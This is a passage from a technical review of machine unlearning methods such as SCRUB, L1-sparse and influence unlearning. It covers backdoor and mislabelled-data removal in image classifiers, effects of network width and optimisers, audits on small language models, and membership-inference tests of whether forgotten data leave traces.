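Both SCRUB and L1-sparse did well when Li and colleagues tested them on a backdoor. The researchers added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to the bottom right corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed the labels to class 0. After unlearning, they measured how often the model predicted class 0 for images with the patch. The best possible result is about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class.

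Most methods brought the rate down and kept accuracy on clean images high. The five exceptions included four entries from the unlearning competition. One was Masked Small Gradients, which shared first place in *Deep Unlearn*, so its success in random forgetting did not carry over to backdoors.

The test barely distinguishes the remaining methods. Even the second-order update passed, although it left the forget error at 0.2% or less on all the other forget sets. A patch that appears only in the forget set may be easier to remove than knowledge that the model also uses for the retained images.

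Results from fine-tuning, which never uses the forget set, give some support for this. Jia and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a similar backdoor without much loss of accuracy. The effect was stronger when they pruned 90% of the weights first.

### Harmful data that are only partly identified

These tests with mislabelled and backdoored images assume that the owner has found every harmful example, but in practice an owner may find only some of them. Cheng and Amiri similarly point out that, for toxic content, it can be impractical to specify exactly which data the model may keep.

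Suppose 5,000 of an owner's 50,000 training images contain a backdoor patch, and the owner finds 4,000 of them. The other 1,000 stay in the retain set, where they make up about 2% of the images, so a model retrained on that set could learn the backdoor again. That model would be the correct reference for removing the influence of the 4,000 images, but a poor guide to whether the owner had removed the backdoor. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the owner wants to unlearn a behaviour, while the retrained model is the reference for untraining particular examples.

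The three methods would run into this problem in different ways:

- L1-sparse unlearning would train on the 1,000 remaining patched images in every epoch. The weights that respond to the patch would then be useful for fitting the retain set, so the penalty would no longer remove them easily.
- SCRUB would push the model away from class 0 on the 4,000 patched images during ascent and train it to predict class 0 on the other 1,000 during descent. The result would depend on the balance between the two, and a final phase of descent alone could restore the backdoor.
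- Influence unlearning would aim for the model retrained on the contaminated retain set. Even a perfect estimate could therefore leave the backdoor working.

Mislabelled data raise the same difficulty. If Kurmanji and colleagues had found only half of the wrong labels in each class, the retain set would have contained 50 correct and 25 incorrect examples labelled as class 0. A third of the examples with that label would still have been wrong, and SCRUB would have trained on them in its descent epochs.

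The forget error cannot reveal this kind of failure, because it covers only the examples the owner has already found. The owner needs to measure the harmful behaviour on new examples, for instance by adding the patch to clean test images or by counting how often the model confuses two classes on images with verified labels.

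## How the results change with the model and its training

Most of the experiments so far used ResNet-18 or a similar network, trained until it made almost no mistakes on its training data. A smaller network memorises less, so there is less to remove, but it is also harder to change its answer on one image without changing its answers on others.

### Wider and narrower networks

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied only a network's width, the number of channels in each layer. They scaled ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 to 21 widths, from 2% to 100% of the standard width, and a simple three-layer network to 13 widths. They call a network overparameterised if it misclassifies less than 0.1% of its training data, and underparameterised if it misclassifies more than 10%.

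Alon and Dar tested SCRUB, L1-sparse unlearning, NegGrad+ and two methods that train on random labels for the forget set, but not influence unlearning. The forget sets held 200 to 1,000 images from a few classes of CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. The researchers retuned every method for each width and goal, trying 100 combinations of settings for SCRUB on the ResNets and 25 for L1-sparse. With three seeds, this took 64,656 unlearning runs.

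Their tuning needs no retrained model. It selects the settings with the lowest value of

(1 − λ) × (goal score) + λ × (rise in validation error).

For privacy, the goal score is the difference between the average loss on the forget set and the average loss on validation images of the same classes. For bias removal, it is the negative of the forget error.

For privacy, the methods usually did best on overparameterised networks, where they made large gains with an increase in test error that Alon and Dar consider reasonable. Some narrow networks also scored well, but mainly because the original model already had similar losses on its training and test images. For bias removal, SCRUB and the other methods that use the forget set again did better on wider networks. L1-sparse unlearning failed to remove the bias, which matters more in wide networks because they memorise the biased examples.

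That failure comes from the goal as much as from the method. In one setting, the forget set was 200 of the 10,000 training images in two CIFAR-10 classes. A model retrained without those 200 images would still classify most of them correctly, and L1-sparse unlearning does not train the network to do worse than that.

The "reasonable cost" also depends on λ. For bias removal, the main comparison sets λ to 0.3, so a 10-point gain in forget error outweighs a rise of up to 23 points in validation error. An owner who cares more about accuracy would choose other settings and might see a smaller advantage from width.

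To see why width helps, Alon and Dar took 300 triplets of one forgotten and two retained images, blended each triplet into 2,500 new images, and compared the predictions on these before and after unlearning. Wide networks usually changed their predictions near the forgotten images and kept them elsewhere. Narrow networks did this less well. L1-sparse unlearning for bias removal was again the exception to this pattern.

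Pruning reduces a network's capacity but can still leave it overparameterised, so these results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that pruning helps unlearning. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 retrained at 95% sparsity still classified at least 99.99% of the retain set correctly, which makes it overparameterised by Alon and Dar's definition. The smaller ResNet-20s no longer met that definition at 90% sparsity. Its retrained version misclassified 7.7% of the retain set under random forgetting, and its test accuracy fell from 91.1% to 86.5%. Pruning still reduced fine-tuning's average gap on this network, but only from 3.0 to 2.5 points.

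### When a network fits its training data perfectly

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* examines a stricter case, in which the model's output equals the target for every training example. If the loss is lowest when the output equals the target, as squared error is, the gradient for each example is zero. The influence step is the inverse Hessian times the difference between two average gradients. Both averages are zero here, so the step would leave the weights unchanged even if the inverse were exact.

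The paper proves this for any single update of the form

original weights − A × (retain gradient) + B × (forget gradient) + random noise,

where A and B are any positive semi-definite matrices, a class that includes the inverse curvature matrices used in influence steps. At a perfect fit, only the noise remains.

A model with two weights and output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ illustrates the problem. The retained example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and the forgotten example has inputs (1, 1) and target 3. Training fits both examples with weights (1, 2). The second weight comes entirely from the forgotten example, but this can't be seen from any gradient. The original weights also have zero loss on the retained example, so a definition that accepted any minimiser of the retain loss would count the original model as already unlearned.

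The paper therefore redefines the target as the simplest of all models that fit the retained data as well as possible, such as the one whose weights have the smallest norm. In the example, that model is (1, 0), which contains nothing from the forgotten point.

This target, the simplest model, can differ from an ordinary retrained model. Gradient descent on the retained example alone reaches (1, 0) if it starts from (0, 0), but (1, 0.3) if it starts from (0, 0.3), because the gradient for the second weight is zero. Deep networks start from random weights, so a method can approach the simplest model and still differ from the retrained one.

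Classifiers trained with cross-entropy never reach a perfect fit in this sense, because their probabilities never reach exactly 1. Their gradients can still become very small, which exposes the weakness of the empirical Fisher that Kunstner and colleagues described. Suppose a two-class model has a single weight, its logit, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. The gradient's magnitude and the true curvature are both about 0.001, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step of about 1. The empirical Fisher instead estimates the curvature as the square of the gradient, 0.000001. The step is then 0.01 with damping of 0.1, and 91 with damping of 0.00001. When gradients are this small, the size of a WoodFisher step depends almost entirely on the damping constant.

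This problem affects SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning less. The proof covers one update, but SCRUB makes many, and SCRUB's gradients grow once the student differs from the teacher. The L1 penalty has a gradient even when the loss has none. In the two-weight example, the penalty would shrink the second weight to zero and leave the first just below 1, close to the paper's target. This could be slow, because the ten-epoch settings worked through earlier move a weight by only about 0.009 without momentum.

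The paper's own method, MinNorm-OG, uses gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss, because output gradients don't vanish when the model fits the data perfectly. It shrinks the weights, but only in directions that leave the outputs on a sample of retained examples roughly unchanged. Ordinary training on retained data then corrects any errors this introduces. In the two-weight example, the output gradient for the retained point is (1, 0), so the method can change only the second weight, which it moves from 2 to 0.

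One experiment used handwritten zeros and ones in two colours. In the retain set each digit always had its own colour, and the forget set contained digits in the other digit's colour. A model trained on both sets has to use shape, while a model trained on the retain set alone can use colour, which is easier to learn. The table gives the median share of images that each unlearned model classified by colour when the methods could use only 1% of the retain set.

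| Method | 5 epochs | 8 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| Squared-weight penalty | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| NegGrad+ | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| MinNorm-OG | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SCRUB was slower than MinNorm-OG but reached the same result after ten epochs, so vanishing gradients did not prevent it from working. The squared-weight penalty, the method in the comparison most similar to L1-sparse unlearning, did little better than fine-tuning. This suggests that shrinking the weights while training on retained data may not be enough for unlearning in a short run, although an L1 penalty could behave differently.

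MinNorm-OG had a clearer advantage in a regression test, where a small network had to recover a sine curve after training on poisoned points. After 1,000 epochs, its largest error was 0.84, against 1.29 for the squared-weight penalty and 2.29 for NegGrad+. The test excluded SCRUB because it needs class probabilities. The guarantees cover linear models, linear networks and two-layer networks, and the experiments are small. The definition therefore has stronger support than the claim that MinNorm-OG would work best on a large network.

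### Training that seeks flat minima

The optimiser also affects unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. Tang and Khanna used SAM and its variant ASAM both to train the original model and to run the unlearning method.

The table shows their results with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for an original model trained with SGD. The columns group the forget sets by how strongly the model had memorised them. Higher scores are better.

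| Method and optimiser | Strongly memorised | Moderately memorised | Barely memorised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse, SGD | 63.4 | 68.7 | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| L1-sparse, ASAM | 66.9 | 75.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
| SCRUB, SGD | 58.4 | 76.1 | 12.7 | 49.1 |
| SCRUB, ASAM | 50.3 | 73.4 | 97.6 | 73.8 |

ASAM modestly improved L1-sparse unlearning on all three forget sets. It raised SCRUB's average score much more, but that gain came entirely from the barely memorised images, and SCRUB's scores on the other two sets fell.

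The score of 12.7 is the product of retain, forget and test factors, and it suggests that the model was damaged. The forget factor cannot fall far below 1 when the images were barely memorised, so the low score must come from the other two factors. If both fell equally, the model lost roughly 64 points of accuracy on both the retain and test sets. ASAM prevented this collapse, but SGD with a lower learning rate might also have prevented it.

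Training the original model for flatness had a weaker effect. With SGD for unlearning, L1-sparse's average rose from 62.0 to between 63.6 and 65.6, depending on which version of SAM was used to train the original model. SCRUB's average ranged from 43.0 to 63.2. Switching from SGD to ASAM for unlearning raised both methods' averages for every original model, but SCRUB's score on strongly memorised images fell each time, in the worst case from 43.2 to 18.1.

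Tang and Khanna's theory may explain this. SAM computes each gradient after a small move that raises the loss, and on ordinary training data this move stops the network from responding to random noise in an image. For forgotten images the objective has the opposite sign, so the network still responds to noise after the move. SAM therefore protects what the network learns from retained data but has no such advantage on the forget set. They also observed that SGD often reached lower accuracy on the forget set than SAM. SAM's lack of advantage there would hurt SCRUB most where the model has the most to forget, while L1-sparse unlearning avoids the problem because it never uses the forget set. The proof covers a two-layer network and a NegGrad+ objective, so applying it to SCRUB is only an analogy.

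### Other image networks, including transformers

Jia and colleagues repeated class forgetting on CIFAR-10 with several architectures, including a Swin Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates the patches within small windows. They trained the Swin Transformer from scratch to compare it with a retrained model. The table gives forget errors, for which the target is 100%.

| Network | Fine-tuning | L1-sparse | Influence unlearning |
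|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s | 83.10% | 98.57% | not reported |
| ResNet-18 | 22.53% | 100.00% | 87.82% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.76% | 96.46% | not reported |
| VGG-16 | 28.00% | not reported | 88.58% |
| Swin Transformer | 8.56% | 98.80% | not reported |

L1-sparse unlearning worked on every architecture tested, while fine-tuning ranged from 9% to 83% with no steady trend as network size changed. On the Swin Transformer, L1-sparse unlearning reached a test accuracy of 80.20%, against 80.14% for retraining, and took 3.9 minutes instead of 153.6, but it lost 1.75 points of retain accuracy.

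The benefit of pruning before unlearning varied with the architecture. At 95% sparsity, fine-tuning's error on the forget set rose by 51 percentage points on ResNet-18 but by only 7 on VGG-16. On VGG-16, influence unlearning's forget-set error rose from 88.58% to 98.78%, but its test accuracy fell from 89.81% to 87.45%.

In random forgetting, L1-sparse's advantage over fine-tuning depended on the network. The average of the four gaps was 2.3 points for L1-sparse and 3.0 for fine-tuning on ResNet-20s, but 1.5 for L1-sparse and 1.6 for fine-tuning on ResNet-50. A fine-tuning control is therefore worth rerunning whenever the architecture changes.

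The evidence for influence unlearning on transformers is poor. Cadet and colleagues tried it with a small vision transformer, and it failed to run on all four datasets.

### An audit of SCRUB on small language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so accuracy on class labels doesn't apply. Researchers usually measure loss or perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. They often test unlearning on the smaller fine-tuning dataset because the model's owner rarely has all the pretraining text.

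The strictest test of SCRUB in this setting is Gulati and Wunder's (2026) audit in *Deletion You Can Check*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records at a time and then tried to remove 200 of them. They used QLoRA, which freezes a compressed version of the model and trains small added matrices called adapters. The records came from ArxivMIA, a set of scientific abstracts, or BookMIA, a set of book excerpts.

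They first check the measurement itself. A membership score compares the forgotten records with records outside the fine-tuning data, and the audit summarises it as an AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random record from one group above a random record from the other. At 0.5 the score cannot tell them apart. The audit accepts a comparison only if a retrained model gives an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. An unlearned model then has to meet four conditions:

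1. Its own AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Its loss on the forget set rises by at least half as much as retraining raises it, while its loss on the retain set changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
3. Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on either retained or held-out text.
4. The run finishes without an infinite loss or a batch loss above 20.

A setting passes only if the model from each of the three seeds meets all four criteria. Averages across seeds don't count, because they can meet the criteria even when no single model does.

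With ArxivMIA, retraining gave an AUC of 0.474 on Llama and 0.473 on Qwen, so the comparison was valid. No setting of SCRUB or of two other approximate methods passed on Llama. The retrained Llama model met every condition with all three seeds, so the standard was achievable.

With BookMIA, the retrained models scored 0.122 (Llama) and 0.257 (Qwen) on the membership test. They appeared to fail, even though they had never been fine-tuned on the forgotten records, because the comparison records came from a different population of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same source as the forgotten records, the Qwen score rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and do not treat it as a confirmed test, so the audit is inconclusive for SCRUB with Qwen.

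The other conditions matter because a broken model can also pass a membership test. Four settings of a method that alternates gradient ascent and descent had an average AUC near 0.5, but they raised perplexity on retained text at least 12-fold.

SCRUB's failure on Llama is strong evidence that it doesn't work in the tested settings, but weaker evidence against the method in general. Gulati and Wunder limited every method to 100 updates and say that the result may not carry over to larger models or to training without adapters. The limit was not especially tight, though, since retraining took only 150 updates. With a fine-tuning set this small, an approximate method can save little time over retraining.

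### Rare data in language models

Average results can hide the people whose data the model memorized most. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this with phone numbers in emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, then compared three forget sets, each 1% of the emails: a random sample, the same sample with every area code replaced by the rarest one in the data, and real emails with rare area codes.

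The second set isolates the effect of rarity, since nothing else in the emails changes. Wei and colleagues measured leakage as the attack's AUC on the unlearned model minus its AUC on the retrained model, divided by its AUC on the retrained model. Zero is ideal, and if the retrained AUC is 0.5, leakage of 0.321 means an AUC of 0.66 on the unlearned model. The table gives results for an attack based on the model's loss.

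| Model | Random emails | Rare code inserted | Real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Llama-2 7B, no unlearning | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2 7B, SCRUB | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |

Before unlearning, GPT-2 leaked 79% more about emails with rare codes than about random ones. After SCRUB, the gap was 92%, because SCRUB reduced leakage by 12% on the random emails and by only 6% on those with rare codes. On Llama-2, SCRUB made a substantial difference only for the inserted codes. When measured with a different attack, based on each text's least likely tokens, GPT-2's leakage was almost unchanged after SCRUB on all three sets.

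Wei and colleagues gave each method a small budget, equal to at most ten passes through the forget set. That is about a tenth of one pass through the training data, whereas SCRUB's CIFAR-10 schedules use three to five full passes through the retain set. They describe SCRUB as stable because it preserves the model's performance, but a method that barely changes the model would also do that. Their results show that light use of SCRUB leaves rare data exposed, and a longer run might remove more.

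Langevin unlearning, which adds noise to the gradients, gave the best balance of privacy and performance. However, this method also adds noise when training the original model, so part of its advantage may come from that model memorising less.

### Curvature estimates for billions of weights

WoodFisher's memory requirements grow quickly with model size. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing 400 gradients instead of building the Hessian would take about 11 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a network of ten million weights. Updating only adapters with 40 million weights would reduce the 11 terabytes to 64 gigabytes, but WoodFisher could then remove only what the adapters had learned.

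Researchers working at this scale usually simplify the curvature much further. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) uses the Sophia optimiser, which keeps one curvature value per weight and ignores interactions between weights. Sophia divides each weight's average gradient by its estimated curvature and limits the size of the result. This limit prevents a curvature estimate that is far too small from producing an enormous step, as can happen with an undamped WoodFisher update. Sophia also takes many small steps, so it can adjust its direction as the gradients change.

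SIMU adds a restriction on which weights can change. It scores the neurons in part of each layer by how much they contribute to the model's answers about the forget set, then updates only the highest-scoring neurons and the attention layers. Agarwal and colleagues intend this to limit the damage from errors in the curvature estimate.

The test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. All three methods in the table combine gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set, as NegGrad+ does. The scores are the share of questions that LLaMA2-7B answers exactly.

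| Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 85.75% |
| Without curvature | 72.75% | 76.50% |
| With curvature | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| SIMU | 20.00% | 78.00% |

Curvature made a large difference to forgetting. SIMU scored almost 6 points higher than the unrestricted curvature method on the retain set, but it also kept about 10 points more of the forget set. The paper's combined scores for the two methods are almost equal, at about 0.796. On the smaller OLMo-1B, SIMU forgot more than the unrestricted method but lost 2.5 points on exact answers in the retain set.

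These results support using curvature in repeated updates, but they provide little evidence about the single influence step. Agarwal and colleagues do not run WoodFisher, measure the error in their curvature estimate or compare the models with a retrained one.

### Pruning before unlearning and pruning after it

Jia and colleagues developed their sparsity methods on images and acknowledge that the methods have not been verified on language. If a language model's owner has only the fine-tuning data, an L1 penalty may shrink weights that are unnecessary for that data but support abilities from pretraining. Penalising only the adapters would avoid this, because setting them to zero returns the model to its state before fine-tuning.

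Pruning a language model can also interfere with unlearning, whether it is done before or after. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that unlearning methods work much worse on language models that are already sparse. Another finding from 2026 is that pruning a language model after unlearning can bring the forgotten knowledge back.

This could happen, for example, in a model that gives a secret answer whenever the sum of two weights exceeds 0.45. If the weights are 0.50 and 0.01, the model gives the answer. Unlearning changes the second weight to −0.10, so the sum falls to 0.40 and the answer disappears. Magnitude pruning then removes the second weight because it is smaller in magnitude, which brings the sum back to 0.50 and restores the answer. The answer returns because unlearning left its source, the first weight, in place and added only a small correction that pruning removed.

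If the owner prunes first, the second weight stays at zero, so unlearning has to lower the first weight to hide the answer. Later pruning can't undo this by deleting a small correction. But the first weight may also support answers that the model should keep, which would make unlearning on the sparse model harder.

The finding about pruning afterwards doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' results, because they prune first and keep the mask fixed during unlearning. It does affect the advice to unlearn a dense network and prune it later so that the forget set doesn't influence the mask, as well as Xiao and colleagues' un-pruning, which ends with a pruning step. L1-sparse unlearning might be less vulnerable, since it trains on retained data while shrinking weights and makes no separate correction against the forget set. In each case, the owner needs to measure forgetting again after pruning,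 and after any other compression before release.

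## How to test whether traces of the data remain

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's average scores exactly and still score individual forgotten examples very differently. In this invented case, an owner removes ten images. The table gives the probability each model assigns to the correct class.

| Forgotten images | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical images | 0.90 | 0.20 |
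| Six other typical images | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two unusual images | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If both models misclassify the images at 0.20, each has a forget error of 20%, so the gap is zero. Comparing all ten probabilities as a group would also show no difference, because each model has eight values of 0.90 and two of 0.20. Only an image-by-image comparison shows that the unlearned model has over-forgotten two images that it should still classify correctly, and that it gets two others right when it should get them wrong.

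Hsu and colleagues found a similar mixture when they used SCRUB to remove half of a CIFAR-10 class. The unlearned model misclassified 12.45% of the forgotten images, only 3 points more than the retrained model. But a simple membership attack labelled 7.10% of the forgotten images as non-members, against 22.50% for the retrained model. At least 5% of the images were therefore misclassified but still labelled as training data.

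### Testing each example separately

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is a membership inference attack that sets a separate standard for each example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* adapted it to unlearning as U-LiRA. The tester works as follows:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, some with the example in question and some without it. These are called shadow models because they imitate the model under test.
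2. Run the unlearning method on the models that trained on the example, with the example in the forget set.
3. Record how confident each model is in the example's correct class, and fit one distribution to the models that forgot the example and another to those that never saw it.
4. Query the released model with the example, and calculate how much more likely its confidence is under the "forgotten" distribution than under the "never seen" one.

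Testers usually convert a model's confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Suppose that for an unusual image the converted values average 2 for models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and 0 for models that never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The released model's confidence is 0.88, which converts to about 2. If both distributions are normal, that value is 7.4 times as likely for a model that once trained on the image as for one that never did.

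For an easy image, the averages might be 2 after forgetting and 4 if the image was never trained on, because the method over-forgets it. A confidence of 0.88 is again 7.4 times as likely after forgetting, but this time because it is too low for an image that was never trained on. A single threshold for all images would miss one of these two cases.

The tester needs the candidate example, similar data, the training procedure, and the unlearning method with its settings. An owner checking their own model has all of these, while an outsider would have to guess some of them. The tester doesn't need the weights or the original model.

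The main drawback is the amount of training. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* estimates that, to test 1,200 examples with 30 unlearned models for each, U-LiRA would need about 270 times the computation of training one shadow model, and RULI, the paper's own test, would need 36 times. The RULI figure looks too low. It appears to assume 30 models at 1.2 times the usual running time, but RULI rotates each example through three roles, so it needs 90 models to get 30 unlearned ones for each example, which would make the figure about 108. Either test is practical for auditing a method, but not for checking every deletion request.

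### Privacy and closeness to retraining

U-LiRA compares models that forgot an example with retrained models that never saw it. But a released model has been through unlearning even if it never saw the example, and removing other data may have changed its output on that example too. RULI therefore makes two comparisons:

- The privacy test compares models that forgot the example with models that never saw it but went through unlearning for other data. This is the distinction an outsider would have to make.
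- The efficacy test compares models that forgot the example with models that never saw it and never went through unlearning. It measures how far unlearning is from retraining.

The researchers first used ordinary LiRA to find 600 CIFAR-10 images that were easy to identify as training data ("vulnerable") and 600 that were hard to identify ("protected"). They then trained 90 shadow models for 50 epochs each. The table gives RULI's results, averaged over ten runs. "Detected" is the share of forgotten images that the test identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of never-seen images, so guessing would give 1%. For the mixed forget set, the privacy figures cover only the vulnerable images.

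| Method and forget set | Privacy accuracy | Privacy, detected | Efficacy accuracy | Efficacy, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, random images of one class | 53.3% | 1.7% | 65.1% | 7.0% |
| SCRUB, vulnerable and protected | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |
| L1-sparse, random images of one class | 51.7% | 1.4% | 65.6% | 18.0% |
| L1-sparse, vulnerable and protected | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |

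SCRUB looks almost private on random images but leaks much more about vulnerable ones. In a single run with only vulnerable images in the forget set, the AUC was 57.0%, but it rose to 73.5% when protected images were added. The researchers suspect that averaging gradients over a mixed batch weakens the update needed to forget the vulnerable images. Their tuning could also contribute, because they chose settings to match the retrained model's average accuracy across both kinds of image.

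L1-sparse, which here means pruning followed by fine-tuning, by contrast reveals little about which images it forgot, but its outputs are easy to distinguish from a retrained model's. In a separate measurement, accuracy on vulnerable images that the model was supposed to keep was 96.2% after retraining, 70.1% after SCRUB and only 45.1% after L1-sparse. Average retain accuracy hid most of this loss, at 94.8% for L1-sparse and 99.8% for retraining. L1-sparse probably does well on privacy partly because it forgets unusual images whether or not anyone asked for their removal.

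The paper attributes this to the network's sparsity of about 60%. It reports that at 7% sparsity, accuracy on the retained vulnerable images changed by only 1–2%, but it doesn't make clear whether that change is measured from the original model or the 60%-sparse one. The explanation holds only if the original model is the baseline.

Tests that pool all the images miss much of the leakage. In one experiment on TinyImageNet, researchers fine-tuned a Swin Transformer and mixed vulnerable images into a random forget set. After SCRUB, RULI detected 10.9% of the vulnerable images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.0% for a pooled attack. After L1-sparse, the figures were 6.3% and 0.8%.

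### What an attack learns to recognise

An attack's score also depends on the examples used to train it. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) measured an attack after every epoch of unlearning. They deliberately overfitted networks, so that training accuracy was about 30 points above test accuracy, and then removed 20% of the training data from them. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MUFAC (face photographs), and two tables of records, Purchase-100 (customers' shopping) and Texas-100 (hospital stays).

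The next table shows how the attack's accuracy on forgotten and unseen data changed over 30 epochs of SCRUB. The figures are approximate.

| Dataset | Simple network | Intermediate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% to 55% | 75% to 58% | 88% to 84% |
| MUFAC | 90% to 65% | near 50% at both ends | 86% to 79% |
| Purchase-100 | early drop to 50%, then 54% | 64% to 57% | 79–81%, no trend |
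| Texas-100 | about 56%, little change | steady fall to 57% | about 79% at both ends |

On tabular data, SCRUB clearly lowered the attack's accuracy only for the intermediate networks. With the simple Purchase-100 network, the attack's accuracy fell to chance almost at once and then partly recovered, so the result depends on when SCRUB stops. With the complex Texas-100 network, the attack briefly became slightly more accurate before returning to its starting level.

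Even the large falls are weaker evidence of privacy than they seem. The attack learned from five shadow models how ordinary training data differ from unseen data. If SCRUB pushes a forgotten image's loss far above normal, the attack will tend to label the image as unseen, and the attack's score will fall. Kurmanji and colleagues' attack learned to separate forgotten images from test images, so it could use these unusually high losses to identify the forgotten ones. An attack accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the attack could have detected this over-forgetting.

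In 2026, Lee, Shin and colleagues applied three attacks to the same models in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*. The attacks used the loss, the confidence in the correct class, and the entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the classes. The results are for forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Score | Retrained | Fine-tuning | SCRUB with rewinding |
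|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack, accuracy | 49.3% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Entropy attack, labelled as members | 61.6% | 91.5% | 69.0% |
| Confidence attack, labelled as non-members | 37.4% | 2.1% | 19.6% |
| Forget error | 17.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

SCRUB forgot too little on every measure here, so its error was too low rather than conspicuously high. In class forgetting, all four of its scores were within 5 points of the retrained model's.

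Lee and colleagues argue that methods like SCRUB protect the property they manipulate, such as loss, but leave other properties open to attack. Their results are a good reason to use several attacks, but the argument can't explain why SCRUB's gap is 6 points for loss and 18 for confidence. An image's loss depends only on the confidence in its correct class, so both attacks use the same information. The attacks differ in how Lee and colleagues score them and in their training data. The loss attack learns to separate forgotten images from test images, while the confidence attack learns to separate retained images from test images.

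They also tested influence unlearning on a network pruned to 95% sparsity. When the images to forget were chosen at random, the unlearned model's error on them was 0.7%, against 6.2% for the retrained model. The confidence attack labelled 2.0% of them as non-members, against 13.7% for the retrained model. Across the four scores, influence unlearning differed from retraining by an average of 8.4 points, nearly twice the gap for fine-tuning on the same network. As in earlier experiments, the influence step seems to have changed the model too little.

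SCRUB's other results varied with the criterion:

- After training with labels swapped between two classes, SCRUB left 140 forgotten images confused between those classes on ResNet-18, against 52 after retraining and 3,471 after fine-tuning. On VGG-16 it left 493, against 42 after retraining.
- On the scoring system from the 2023 unlearning competition, SCRUB got 0.060 and fine-tuning 0.061, where higher is better.
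- In another test, the researchers added faint random noise to training images and later checked whether the model's gradients still matched that noise. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 1.02% of the images after SCRUB, which is chance level, and 2.93% after fine-tuning.

Earlier research had suggested that approximate unlearning fails the noise test. Lee and colleagues attribute SCRUB's success to a broader search for settings.

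### Training the model a little further

Some traces don't show in a model's outputs until the model is trained again. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* uses such traces to test whether a model was trained on a class and then made to forget it. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a sample of the suspected class, together with data that preserve the model's other abilities, and counts the updates until accuracy on that class reaches 75%. If the model learns the class unusually fast, it has probably trained on that class before. The basic attack needs access to the weights. On CIFAR-100, the attacker also had 20% of the class's data.

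The table shows attack accuracy after class forgetting on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where 50% is guessing.

| Model | Forget error | LiRA on outputs | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 57.5% | 86.3% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| SCRUB | 100.0% | 64.4% | 61.6% |
| L1-sparse | 100.0% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

All four methods look successful if judged by forget error alone. Fine-tuning also looks fairly good under LiRA, but the model quickly recovers the forgotten class. The researchers found that a forgotten class can remain tightly grouped in the hidden layers after the model stops predicting it. Across the methods they tested, the mismatch between these groupings and the retrained model's correlated with the attack's accuracy at 0.88.

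An L1 penalty seems to help remove these features. When the researchers took the penalty out of their own unlearning method, the attack on forgotten classes became much more accurate. This fits the table, where L1-sparse does better than plain fine-tuning, although it still leaves a detectable trace. The results don't show whether L1-sparse does better than SCRUB. Most of the true-positive rates in the paper are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about sixteen forgotten classes.

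For individual images, the attacker fine-tunes the model on retained data and then runs LiRA. On CIFAR-10, this attack identified forgotten images with 58.4% accuracy after influence unlearning, but with less than 52% accuracy after unlearning by fine-tuning, SCRUB or L1-sparse. The attack was more accurate against a vision transformer on CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad ones. Its accuracy was 72.7% for influence unlearning, 63.3% for SCRUB, 57.6% for L1-sparse and 57.0% for fine-tuning, compared with 51.4% for retraining.

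The paper's explanation is that the unlearned model's accuracy on forgotten images looks right only because the model hasn't finished training on the retained data, and that further training raises this accuracy more than it raises test accuracy. SCRUB's CIFAR-20 model fits this explanation because it classified only 76.6% of the retain set correctly, against nearly 100% after retraining. Such low accuracy also suggests that the run was poorly tuned. A fairer test of SCRUB would start from a model whose final descent epochs had restored accuracy on the retain set.

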